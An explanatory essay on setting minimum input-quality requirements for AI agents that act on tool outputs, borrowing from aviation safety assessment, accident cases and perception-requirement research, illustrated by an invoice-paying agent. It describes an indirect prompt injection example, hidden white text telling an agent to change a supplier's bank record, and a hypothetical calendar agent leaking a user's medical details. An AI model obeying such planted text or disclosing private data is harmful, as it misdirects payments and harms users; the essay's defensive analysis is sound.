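# Specifying minimum input quality for AI agents that act on tool and retrieval outputs

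## How agents take in information, and how aviation sets requirements for sensors

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and takes actions based on what they return. The tools may be search engines, databases, mail clients, payment systems or other agents. Apart from its instructions and what its model learned in training, an agent's only information is the text the tools return, and that text can be missing, out of date, wrong or planted by an attacker. Specifying minimum input quality means stating how good this information must be before the agent may act on it.

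Aircraft designers have faced a similar problem for decades, since an autopilot also acts on readings it cannot otherwise check. They start from the accident they want to avoid and work back to how often a sensor may give a misleading reading and how soon the crew must be alerted. The method is an attractive model for agents, though there have been aviation accidents in which engineers followed it and got the wrong answer.

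### The agent loop

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a furniture maker has emailed an invoice for 40 chairs at $300 each, $12,000 in all. The developer has given the agent standing instructions to pay invoices that match an approved order, and has connected it to four tools: the mailbox, the purchasing database, the file of suppliers' bank details and the payment system.

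The program that runs the agent first gives the model one long text containing the instructions and a description of each tool. The model responds with a request to open the email. The program carries out the request, adds the email to the end of the text and runs the model again on all of it. This time the model requests the purchase order whose number appears in the email, and the database returns an order for 40 chairs at $300 each, approved by the facilities manager. On the third turn, the model requests and receives the bank record, which gives the account into which the company pays this supplier. The model compares the three documents, finds that the quantity, price and account number agree, and requests a payment of $12,000. The program sends the money and the loop ends.

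An input is anything an agent reads while working that neither its user nor its developer wrote, including search results, documents, tool returns and messages from other agents. In the invoice case, the inputs are the email, the purchase order and the bank record. The agent cannot see the chairs or the bank directly, so it pays if these three texts are consistent with each other.

Those pieces of text also arrive in the same stream as the developer's instructions. Markers show the model where the email begins and ends, but they work only as well as the model has been trained to use them. No hard barrier stops the model from following a sentence in the email as if it were an instruction.

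### How inputs go wrong

Input faults fall into five kinds, and the invoice agent can meet every one of them.

| Fault | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Missing | The purchasing database times out, or returns no order although one exists |
| Stale | The supplier changed banks in March and the bank record still gives the old account |
| Wrong | A clerk typed 400 chairs into the purchase order instead of 40 |
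| Misleading | The order is genuine and its figures are right, but the company has already paid for it against an earlier copy of the invoice |
| Hostile | A thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox sends the invoice with a different account number |

Failures in these five categories can also be divided into loud and quiet. A loud failure produces an explicit signal, such as a timeout or an error message. In a quiet failure, the input looks normal but its content is wrong. Missing data can be either. A database that times out fails loudly, but one that returns "no matching order" because its index is only half rebuilt fails quietly. Stale, wrong and misleading inputs are mostly quiet. Hostile inputs are quiet by design, because the attacker makes them look normal, as a thief does with an invoice.

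The second distinction matters more for safety than the first. After a loud failure, the agent can try again, wait or hand the case to a person. A single rule ("stop on any error") covers all loud failures, whatever their cause, but doesn't catch quiet ones. Another input sometimes reveals a quiet failure, as when the invoice bills for 40 chairs and the order shows 400. But the old bank account contradicts nothing else the agent reads, unless the email quotes the new one.

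An attacker can plant a false fact in an input, such as the thief's account number, or plant an instruction. For example, the email might contain a line of white text on a white background that tells any AI system handling the invoice to change the supplier's bank record before paying. Planting instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it serve the attacker, is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to type to the model, as in direct prompt injection, and only has to leave text where the agent will retrieve it. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that applications that take in arbitrary retrieved content and can also call other software let attackers target users remotely, and they demonstrated attacks on their own test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. A planted instruction is more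 dangerous than a false fact because a false account number spoils one payment, whereas an instruction can make the agent use any of its tools for the attacker.

### From the severity of a failure to its tolerable probability

Aviation engineers begin with a hazard assessment. They list the ways an aircraft's functions could fail and class each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assigns a tolerable probability to each class. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that gives manufacturers of large aircraft one accepted way to meet the rules, sets out the following scale.

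| Class | Effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew that may no longer cope, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
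| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The probabilities are fleet-wide averages. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

The strictest figure, one in a billion per flight hour, was derived from an observed accident rate. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the world saw about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and people in the industry attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or four per ten million hours. They set an objective of less than one per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth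 of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 100 is a round guess. Anyone who wants to derive a figure for another technology in the same way needs an accident rate to start from.

Engineers next divide the allowance among components with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure condition at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. If any one of several events would cause the failure, engineers add their probabilities, as long as these are small. They multiply the probabilities when two events must happen together, provided the events are independent.

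If a catastrophic condition arises only when two sensors give misleading readings in the same hour, each sensor may fail about three times in 100,000 hours, because 3 × 10⁻⁵ squared is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the allowance of one in a billion. Nobody could directly test for one failure in a billion hours, but a manufacturer can test each sensor against the lower requirement. This calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. If one in a hundred of those failures has a cause that affects both sensors at once, that shared cause alone produces the condition at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times the allowance.

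The FAA therefore requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. A set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of one another. For example, if the same ice can block two sensors, losing both counts as one failure. The agency also describes its probability figures as an aid to engineering judgment, not a substitute for it.

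The FAA also treats undetected failures as a hazard in their own right. It calls a failure latent if nobody detects it and no system announces it when it occurs, which makes it similar to an agent's quiet failure. Manufacturers must first try to eliminate latent failures that could combine with another fault to create a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Where they cannot, they must shorten the time the fault can stay hidden. One accepted test is that the failure rate multiplied by that time should not exceed one in a thousand, so a part that fails silently once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. The same arithmetic applies to bank records, since the longer a company goes without confirming its suppliers' accounts, the larger the share of them that will be out of date.

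### What a landing aircraft needs from a satellite signal

A failure probability does not yet tell a manufacturer what a navigation signal must be like. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the performance of satellite navigation by four characteristics:

- Accuracy is the closeness of the indicated position to the true one in normal operation, usually stated as the error that the system stays within 95% of the time.
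- Integrity is the trust that a sensor will not be dangerously wrong without warning in time. Computer security uses the same word for protection against tampering, so "signal integrity" is the safer name for the aviation sense.
- Continuity is the probability that a service which is working when an operation begins will go on working until it ends.
- Availability is the share of time in which the service meets the other three requirements.

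Integrity and continuity correspond closely to the two ways an agent's input can fail, since it can be wrong with no sign of error or it can be noticeably missing. The Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal's *Civil Aviation Requirements for Aeronautical Telecommunication* (2019), which adopts ICAO's standards into national rules, defines both terms for the older radio landing system. The level of integrity is the probability that the system does not radiate false guidance, and the level of continuity is the probability that it does not lose the guidance signal.

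ICAO's numbers depend on what the aircraft is doing. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) summarises them for users of EGNOS, a European system that corrects GPS signals and monitors them for faults. The table compares an aircraft crossing an ocean with one on a Category I precision approach, in which the signal guides the pilot down to a height of 60 metres or somewhat more. At that height, the pilot must see the runway or climb away.

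| Requirement | Ocean crossing | Category I approach |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 3.7 km | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | None | 4 to 6 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 7.4 km | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | None | 10 to 35 m |
| Time to alert | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Allowed integrity risk | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Allowed continuity risk | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ per hour | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
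| Availability | 99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% |

The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate without an alert. The time to alert is the longest delay allowed between the system going out of tolerance and the crew's equipment giving the warning. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the crew gets no warning within the time to alert. Engineers divide these allowances among components much as they divide a failure probability. For example, the time to alert for a Category I approach is six seconds, of which EGNOS has 5.2 and the cockpit display has 0.8, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*.

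ICAO's standard for a good position depends on how the crew is about to use it, so the same receiver, with the same satellites overhead, can be good enough over the Atlantic but not good enough a minute before landing.

A receiver calculates a protection level, a cautious upper bound on its position error, because it cannot measure the error itself without knowing its true position. The true error should exceed this bound only about once in ten million cases. The receiver calculates the bound from how the visible satellites are spread across the sky and from error estimates that EGNOS broadcasts. EGNOS gets those estimates from ground stations whose surveyed positions are accurate to within centimetres, so a drifting satellite shows up as a mismatch with a known location.

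For example, an aircraft might be on a Category I approach to a runway where the vertical alert limit is 35 metres. The receiver calculates a vertical protection level of 22 metres and continues to give guidance. Then a disturbance in the upper atmosphere cuts off two satellites. The remaining satellites are close together in the sky, and the protection level rises to 38 metres. Because this is above the alert limit, the receiver withdraws its vertical guidance and the crew climb away. The true error may be only three metres, but the receiver can no longer rule out a dangerous one. A protection level of 38 metres would be acceptable for a less demanding type of approach with a vertical alert limit of 50 metres.

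The system cannot tolerate a true error of 45 metres when the protection level is 22 metres, because the receiver detects no fault and the crew follow false guidance towards the ground. ICAO's requirements strongly favour losing the signal over an undetected error like this. Over a 150-second approach, the allowed risk of losing the signal is 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 400 times the allowed risk of a dangerous error without warning. Crews accept many unnecessary climbs to avoid such errors. An invoice agent could make the same trade-off by withholding payment whenever it could not verify the account, but it would first need an equivalent of the protection level, a dependable bound on how wrong its inputs might be.

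None of these probabilities covers an attacker. The FAA's circular lists outside events that engineers must consider, such as icing, lightning and bird strikes, but expressly excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. The European Union names deliberate jamming and spoofing (the broadcast of false satellite signals) among the limitations of EGNOS and leaves their detection and control to local authorities. The omission makes sense because sabotage, unlike lightning, doesn't happen at some average rate, but requirements for agents that read email from strangers must account for attackers.

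### Requirements for stored data

Much of what an agent reads is more like a chart or a database than a live signal. Aviation also has a standard for this kind of data. DO-200B, from the US standards body RTCA, governs how companies process the data that aircraft carry, such as the positions of runways and obstacles. It requires them to specify seven attributes of the data, each with an obvious counterpart in the bank record.

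- Accuracy: the account number is the supplier's.
- Resolution: the record is fine enough for its use, down to the branch or the cent.
- Assurance level: how confident the user can be that storage and processing have not corrupted the data, with more confidence required where corrupt data would do more harm.
- Traceability: the company can find out who entered the account number and from what document.
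- Timeliness: the record is valid on the day of payment.
- Completeness: no supplier or field is missing.
- Format: the payment system can read the record without guessing.

According to the training and consulting firm AFuzion, the standard's predecessor dealt mostly with navigation data, while the newer versions cover aeronautical data more broadly and add data security and mandatory quality management. AFuzion also stresses that these are minimum standards, which users must often exceed because no standard can address every source and format.

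Five of the seven attributes describe the data itself, and someone could check them by examining the record or comparing it with the real world. The other two, assurance level and traceability, describe the record's history. An agent that receives only the text of a bank record has the account number but no information about where that number came from, which is almost the only difference between a forged entry and an honest one.

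### When the hazard assessment is wrong: the Boeing 737 MAX

Everything in the derivation depends on the first step, choosing a severity class. The 737 MAX is an example of that step going wrong.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new, larger engines that tended to pitch its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS activated when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues.

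In a hazard assessment that followed FAA guidance, Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traced that classification to assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer movement, counter it at once with the ordinary controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might set MCAS off. The test pilots therefore did not face the other symptoms a real crew would: a control column shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree.

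On October 29, 2018, the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right, and 157 people died. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were somewhat plausible, since another crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, cut the power to the stabilizer motor and finished the trip. But the NTSB observed that the three crews responded in three different ways, none of them as the assessment had assumed.

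The FAA's present scale allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, which is 10,000 times stricter. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would also have excluded a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger it. Better data on how often angle-of-attack sensors break would not have revealed the mistake, because the requirement that followed from the "major" classification was itself wrong, and the sensor may have met it. The crews also could not count on a warning that the two sensors disagreed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* devotes a chapter to how that alert came to be non-functioning on the aircraft.

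The FAA's 2024 circular now asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise an indication and can act on it in time. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet put useful probabilities on crew errors. A company relies on the same kind of assumption about human response when it treats a misdirected payment as minor because an accountant will surely notice it.

### When redundant sensors fail together: Air France 447

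The Airbus A330 flying as Air France 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had the redundancy that MCAS lacked. It measured airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow, and each probe fed its own computer. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigator, the flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, they discarded it and averaged the remaining two. If those two then diverged, they rejected both and switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections against a stall.

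This scheme works well when one probe is bad. If the three speeds are 275, 274 and 60 knots, the median is 274 and the computers discard the faulty probe. But if ice blocks two probes to a similar degree, the speeds might be 275, 62 and 60. The median is then 62, and the computers would discard the only correct reading. As a partial safeguard, the Airbus computers also switched to the less protected mode when the chosen speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

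Over the Atlantic, the probes most likely filled with ice crystals faster than their heaters could melt them. These conditions exceeded those for which the probes had qualified. Airbus had tested against stricter icing conditions than the regulations demanded, including some with ice crystals, but the BEA pointed out that no wind tunnel could reproduce everything a crew might meet, and that scientists did not know precisely what clouds above 30,000 feet contain. The three speed channels had separate wiring and computers, but this did not protect them from the weather because all three probes were in the same air.

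The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, so the failure was no longer hidden. Blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two. But the crew did not connect what they saw with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Their control inputs put the aircraft into a stall that they never recognised, and it hit the sea with 228 people on board four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Here too, the hazard assessment had relied on the crew. Airbus classed a sudden drop in indicated speeds as "major" because pilots were trained in the procedure. It kept that classification after operators had reported 16 incidents between February 2005 and March 2009 in which ice or water might have blocked at least two probes, nine of them in 2008.

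Under the FAA's current definition, if the same cloud can block three probes, their loss counts as a single failure. The invoice agent's email, purchase order and bank record may have the same problem, even when all three agree. If a clerk updated the bank record from an earlier email by the thief who sent the current one, the match between the email and the record is not evidence that either is correct. Any count of sources must therefore include only independent ones.

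Proposals for specifying what agents may act on fall into four main groups. The first derives a quality threshold from the harm to be avoided, as aviation does and as engineers have tried to do for machine perception. The second limits what untrusted inputs can cause, for example with source labels that record how far to trust the data's origin. The third requires several independent sources to agree before the agent acts. The fourth trains the agent to cope with bad inputs.

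## Deriving input requirements from the harm to be avoided

A company could require that 99% of the bank records its invoice agent reads be correct, without basing that number on the losses that errors would cause. If the agent pays whatever account is in the record, one payment in a hundred may go to the wrong account, but if it confirms every account with the supplier first, the company could tolerate much less accurate records. The advantage of the aviation approach is that it replaces such guesses with a requirement derived from the harm, in this case from the rate of misdirected payments the company can tolerate.

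Engineers who build machine vision for aircraft have found a way to compute this backward step from harm to input requirements. Their problem resembles an agent's more than the Pitot probe problem did, because the errors of a neural network that interprets camera images depend on what the camera sees, and no manufacturer can list the network's failure rate on a data sheet.

### From a failure limit to a safe set

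*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) describes a perception system by a list of numbers called its performance characteristics, written η (eta). For a camera that looks for other aircraft, η might contain the chance of detecting one and the width of the field of view. The method also needs a closed-loop simulator, which contains the perception system, the controller that acts on its output and the world that responds, so that each action changes what the system perceives next. The derivation has four steps.

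1. Choose a value of η and simulate one episode, in which the perception system makes random errors of the kind and frequency that η describes.
2. Check the episode against a safety condition, such as two aircraft never coming too close, and record whether it failed.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of episodes that fail is an estimate of P_fail(η), the probability of failure with perception of that quality.
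4. Compare the estimate with γ (gamma), the largest tolerable probability of failure. All values of η for which P_fail(η) < γ make up the safe set, written {η : P_fail(η) < γ}.

The requirement is the safe set, which is a region rather than a single cut-off, so a designer may be able to accept a narrower field of view in exchange for better detection.

A failure probability estimated from a finite number of episodes can be wrong, so Katz and colleagues add a confidence level, δ (delta). A value of η counts as safe only if the probability that P_fail(η) lies below γ is greater than δ, which they set at 0.95. In one version of the method, they start by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and update on each result. With γ = 0.1, a value of η then first qualifies after 28 episodes if none of them fail. If one does fail, the value does not qualify until further successes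 lower the estimated failure probability enough.

Their first demonstration is a pendulum that a controller tries to balance upright using camera images. Here the two components of η are the typical errors in the estimated angle and the estimated speed of rotation. An episode fails if the pendulum tips 45 degrees from the vertical. Katz and colleagues tried 21 values of each component, giving a grid of 441 points, and ran 10,000 episodes at each point with γ = 0.1.

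The second demonstration is a camera-based system for avoiding other aircraft, described by three characteristics. The camera's chance of detecting an aircraft falls linearly with distance, and the first two characteristics are the distance at which that chance reaches zero and the chance at zero distance. If the chance starts at 1 and reaches zero at 2,000 metres, the camera has a 75% chance of detecting an aircraft 500 metres away. The third characteristic is the horizontal field of view, from 30 to 100 degrees. Katz and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters at each point on a 21 × 21 × 8 grid of these characteristics, counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, and set γ at 0.3.

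The limit of 0.3 appears to be the share of dangerous encounters that the system may fail to resolve, since the encounters come from a model in which every pair of aircraft nearly collides unless one takes avoiding action. Converting it into a rate per flight hour, like those on the FAA's scale, would require knowing how often such encounters occur. Katz and colleagues use 0.3 to demonstrate a method, not as a certification target, and don't derive it from any accident rate. It would be far too high for an airliner, but a regulator could use the same method with a much smaller number.

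Testing the full grid took 4.4 million episodes for the pendulum and 35 million for the aircraft. The paper's main contribution is a way to avoid most of this work. Similar values of η usually have similar failure probabilities, so the program counts each result as partial evidence about neighbouring points. It spends most of its episodes on points that look safe or that it has hardly tried. On the pendulum, it found most of the safe set in 500 episodes. After 2,000, it had wrongly admitted two points, fewer than a confidence level of 0.95 allows.

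Simulating the whole loop is resource-intensive, but it can expose safety violations that testing a component alone would miss. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which simulation revealed several such violations. *CODEI* (2025) extends the approach to automated vehicles, deriving perception requirements from the queries that their planning software makes during simulated drives.

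### Weighting errors by their consequences

A perception system can be more accurate on average than another and still be less safe. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using the same pendulum. Suppose it leans 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, to one side. If the camera system overestimates the lean by 0.2 radians, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical, but if the system underestimates it by the same amount, the controller receives a reading of upright and does nothing. A standard measure such as mean squared error counts the two mistakes as equal.

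Corso and colleagues therefore calculate a risk for each possible error in each situation, which is the future harm expected if the system makes that error there. A more cautious version averages over only the worst outcomes. They add this risk to the penalty that the network minimises in training, and they also collect extra training images from situations where an error matters most. On the pendulum with noisy images, adding the risk to the penalty raised the average time before a fall from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

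Corso and colleagues then trained a network to detect aircraft and tested it in 1,000 encounters. The extra images alone reduced near mid-air collisions by 33%, and the two techniques together reduced them by 37%. They add that this does not guarantee safety and that such systems still need separate testing.

Situations with just enough time to avoid a collision received the most weight. Situations where the aircraft were about to collide received little, because detecting the other aircraft no longer changed the outcome. The weight measures how much the error affects the outcome, not how dangerous the situation is.

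The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent's bank records. A wrong telephone number may have no effect on the payment. An error that makes a legitimate account look doubtful delays the supplier's payment by a few days, but the company loses $12,000 if a thief's account looks legitimate. A file with 99% of its fields correct could be more dangerous than one with 95% correct, if the errors in the first are all in the account numbers. A useful requirement therefore has to limit particular errors, which a single accuracy score for the whole file can't do.

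### The invoice agent in the same terms

Each element of the derivation has a counterpart in the invoice case.

| Element | Collision avoidance | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characteristics, η | Detection range, detection probability, field of view | Share of bank records that are out of date, share of purchase orders with a wrong figure, share of searches that miss an existing order |
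| Simulator | Random encounters between two aircraft | Test copies of the mailbox, databases and payment system, with faults planted at the rates in η |
| Safety condition | No near mid-air collision | No money to an account that isn't the supplier's, no overpayment, no invoice paid twice |
| Failure limit, γ | 0.3 per encounter | Largest tolerable probability of a bad payment per invoice |
| Confidence, δ | 0.95 | 0.95, or higher for larger sums |

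The agent is in one respect easier to simulate than the aircraft, because a test copy of a bank record is the same kind of text as the original, whereas a computer-generated sky only approximates a real one. The company can also test the same agent that it will use.

Realistic combinations of faults are harder to produce. If a tester plants false account numbers in emails and bank records independently, the same number will rarely appear in both, whereas it will appear in both every time a thief gets a clerk to update the record. Planting the faults independently would therefore make the simulator's estimate of P_fail much too low.

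The controllers also differ. Corso and colleagues used one that followed fixed rules, so they could calculate what it would do with any wrong estimate. An agent's controller is a language model, so testers have to measure how it responds to a wrong input. The useful measure is the adoption rate, the fraction of wrong inputs received that the agent carries into its final answer or action. For a single kind of fault, P_fail is roughly the fault rate multiplied by the adoption rate. A company can lower the fault rate by cleaning up its records, or lower the adoption rate by using an agent that catches more of the errors in them.

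### From losses to requirements

Before running the simulator, analysts have to decide what counts as a failure and which characteristics belong in η. Several groups have proposed doing this for AI agents with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes its basic model, in which controllers send control actions to a process and receive feedback from it. Analysts list the unsafe control actions and trace how each could come about. An agent's inputs are its feedback, so the analysis identifies the false or missing inputs that would make it act dangerously. Boeing skipped this step when it tested MCAS in a simulator, moving the stabilizer without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement.

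In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. It can arise even when no component has failed. The analyst rewrites each hazard as a constraint. For instance, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) turns the hazard that an agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders into the constraint that it must not do so.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) work through a longer example, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected and what each of them values, turn each value into a possible loss,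 and look for behaviour that could cause it. Here the user values privacy, the loss is disclosure, and the dangerous behaviour is putting private details in an email. They therefore require notifications to contain only essential details unless the user authorises more. They turn this requirement into a rule, enforceable by software outside the agent, that blocks any email containing data private to someone other than the recipient.

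For the invoice agent, the loss is money and the hazard is a payment request that names an account the supplier doesn't own. One unsafe control action is to request payment using a bank record that nobody has checked since the supplier changed banks. The constraint is that the agent must not pay into an unconfirmed account, so the bank record must show when someone last confirmed it. Testing the record only for accuracy would not have revealed the need for that date.

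Doshi and colleagues derive rules about where data may flow and in what order the agent may use its tools, rather than tolerable error rates. They want certainty for cases such as medical records, where even an unlikely leak may be unacceptable. STPA can therefore supply the safety condition and the list of characteristics for a simulator, but it does not set γ or the acceptable values of η.

### Dividing the failure limit among layers

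*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to put probabilities on an agent's safeguards. An assume-guarantee contract states that if certain assumptions hold, a component will deliver a certain property with at least a given probability. The paper links three such components in a chain, so that each guarantee supplies the next component's assumption.

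Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot in a care home that must visit three residents and bring water to those who need it. Before the robot looks at anything, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's wishes and the home's rules. The second layer checks whether present conditions allow the robot to act, and excludes a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third supervises movement and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. They argue that no single check could do all three jobs, because the necessary information arrives at different times.

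They give the layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. There are two sound ways to combine them.

If it isn't known how the layers' failures are related, the worst case is that they never coincide. Their probabilities then add up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the system is safe with a probability of at least 0.77, however the failures are correlated.

If testers can measure how often each layer succeeds on the cases that the earlier layers got right, they can multiply those rates to find how often all the layers succeed. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the first layer succeeds in 95% of cases, the second in 94% of the cases the first got right, and the third in 96% of the cases both got right. All three then succeed at a rate of 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. This calculation is exact and does not assume independence, but it requires data on the layers working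 together. Multiplying the three original figures gives 0.787, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

The paper also contains a third formula, which starts from the floor of 0.77 and adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. The result is an upper bound, although Bensalem and colleagues call it a lower bound. In their example it comes to 0.830, while the exact figure is 0.826. Certifying a system with this formula would overstate its safety, and the more often the layers failed together, the larger the overstatement could be.

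One weak layer also limits the whole chain. If the second layer's success probability drops to 0.75, the floor falls to 0.62. Raising both other layers to 0.99 then lifts the floor only to 0.73.

In the invoice case, the first layer would check that company policy allows this kind of payment. The second would check that the database responded, that an approved order exists and that someone has recently confirmed the bank record. The third would check that the account and amount in the payment request are the ones the agent verified. Minimum input quality is then the second layer's guarantee and the third layer's assumption. The floor also gives a simple way to divide γ. If the company tolerates one bad payment in 1,000, each of the three layers may fail once in 3,000 payments.

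These contracts are far from sufficient for certification. Even the more favourable figure of 0.857 means that one task in seven goes wrong, and it is calculated from estimates chosen for illustration. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge the remaining problems. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, which rules out the standard statistical bounds. Several layers may rely on the same language model, so one misreading can make them all fail. Someone must also measure the probabilities again whenever the developer changes the model.

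### Open-ended tasks

The second layer in that chain depends on the operational design domain, the stated conditions within which a system's safety claims hold. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending it to AI systems in general, defining a domain by its application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise, the protected groups the system may affect and the assets at stake. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adopted a definition that covers any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026).

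Many agents have no such domain. A general assistant might book a flight and then summarise a medical paper. Nobody can list the characteristics of every input it may read, and its simulator would need to contain most of the internet. The severity of an error also changes with the task. A wrong date is harmless in a summary of a novel but may be serious in a prescription, so a general assistant has no single γ. Khlaaf accepts this point and considers the risks of general models intractable to evaluate until someone defines where the models will operate.

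She also raises the deeper difficulty that fault trees were developed for hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, meaning the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the triggering condition occurs. An agent that misreads invoices with two account numbers will keep misreading them, so a wear rate can't describe its failures.

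We can still define a failure rate for such an agent, because the triggering invoices arrive with some frequency. But that rate depends on both the agent and the company's current mix of suppliers. If the company takes over a competitor whose suppliers all print two account numbers, the rate will jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Errors of meaning

Position error is measured in metres, so an error of 3 metres is better than one of 45, and a protection level can set a bound between them. Most of an agent's inputs have no such scale. An account number with one wrong digit is no closer to correct than one with ten wrong digits, since both send the money to the wrong place. Deleting "not" from an emailed instruction changes only three letters but reverses its meaning. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined a distance between meanings that would let a guarantee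 weaken gradually as inputs get worse.

The method of Christensen and colleagues depends on such a distance. They build an operational domain from recorded situations by treating each one as a point in a space of numerical parameters, such as altitude and speed. A new situation counts as inside the domain if it lies close enough to the recorded points. This works for flights, but there is no obvious equivalent for deciding whether a new email is close enough to the recorded ones.

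A table of discrete errors avoids the need to measure how far apart two answers are, at least for narrow tasks. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer aircraft along taxiways. They ran its neural network on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. Among 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network was correct in 67.5%, answered "left" in 30.4% and "right" in 2.1%. They replaced the camera and network with these percentages, connected them to simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. The calculation needs only the frequency of each confusion and what the controller does next, not a distance between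 "left" and "right".

An equivalent table for bank records could have three rows for the true state of an account (current, replaced or fraudulent) and columns for what the agent finds in the file. Păsăreanu and colleagues say their approach assumes that the test cases are representative and that the mix of inputs stays the same, and this one does too. It also requires a short list of possible errors, which is available for an invoice but not for a free-form research question.

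### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose testers run an agent on n independent tasks and see no failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

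Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 1%. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
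| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers need over 50% more trials to support the same claim. The trials must also be independent and resemble real work, so 3,000 copies of one invoice with different dates count as closer to one trial than to 3,000.

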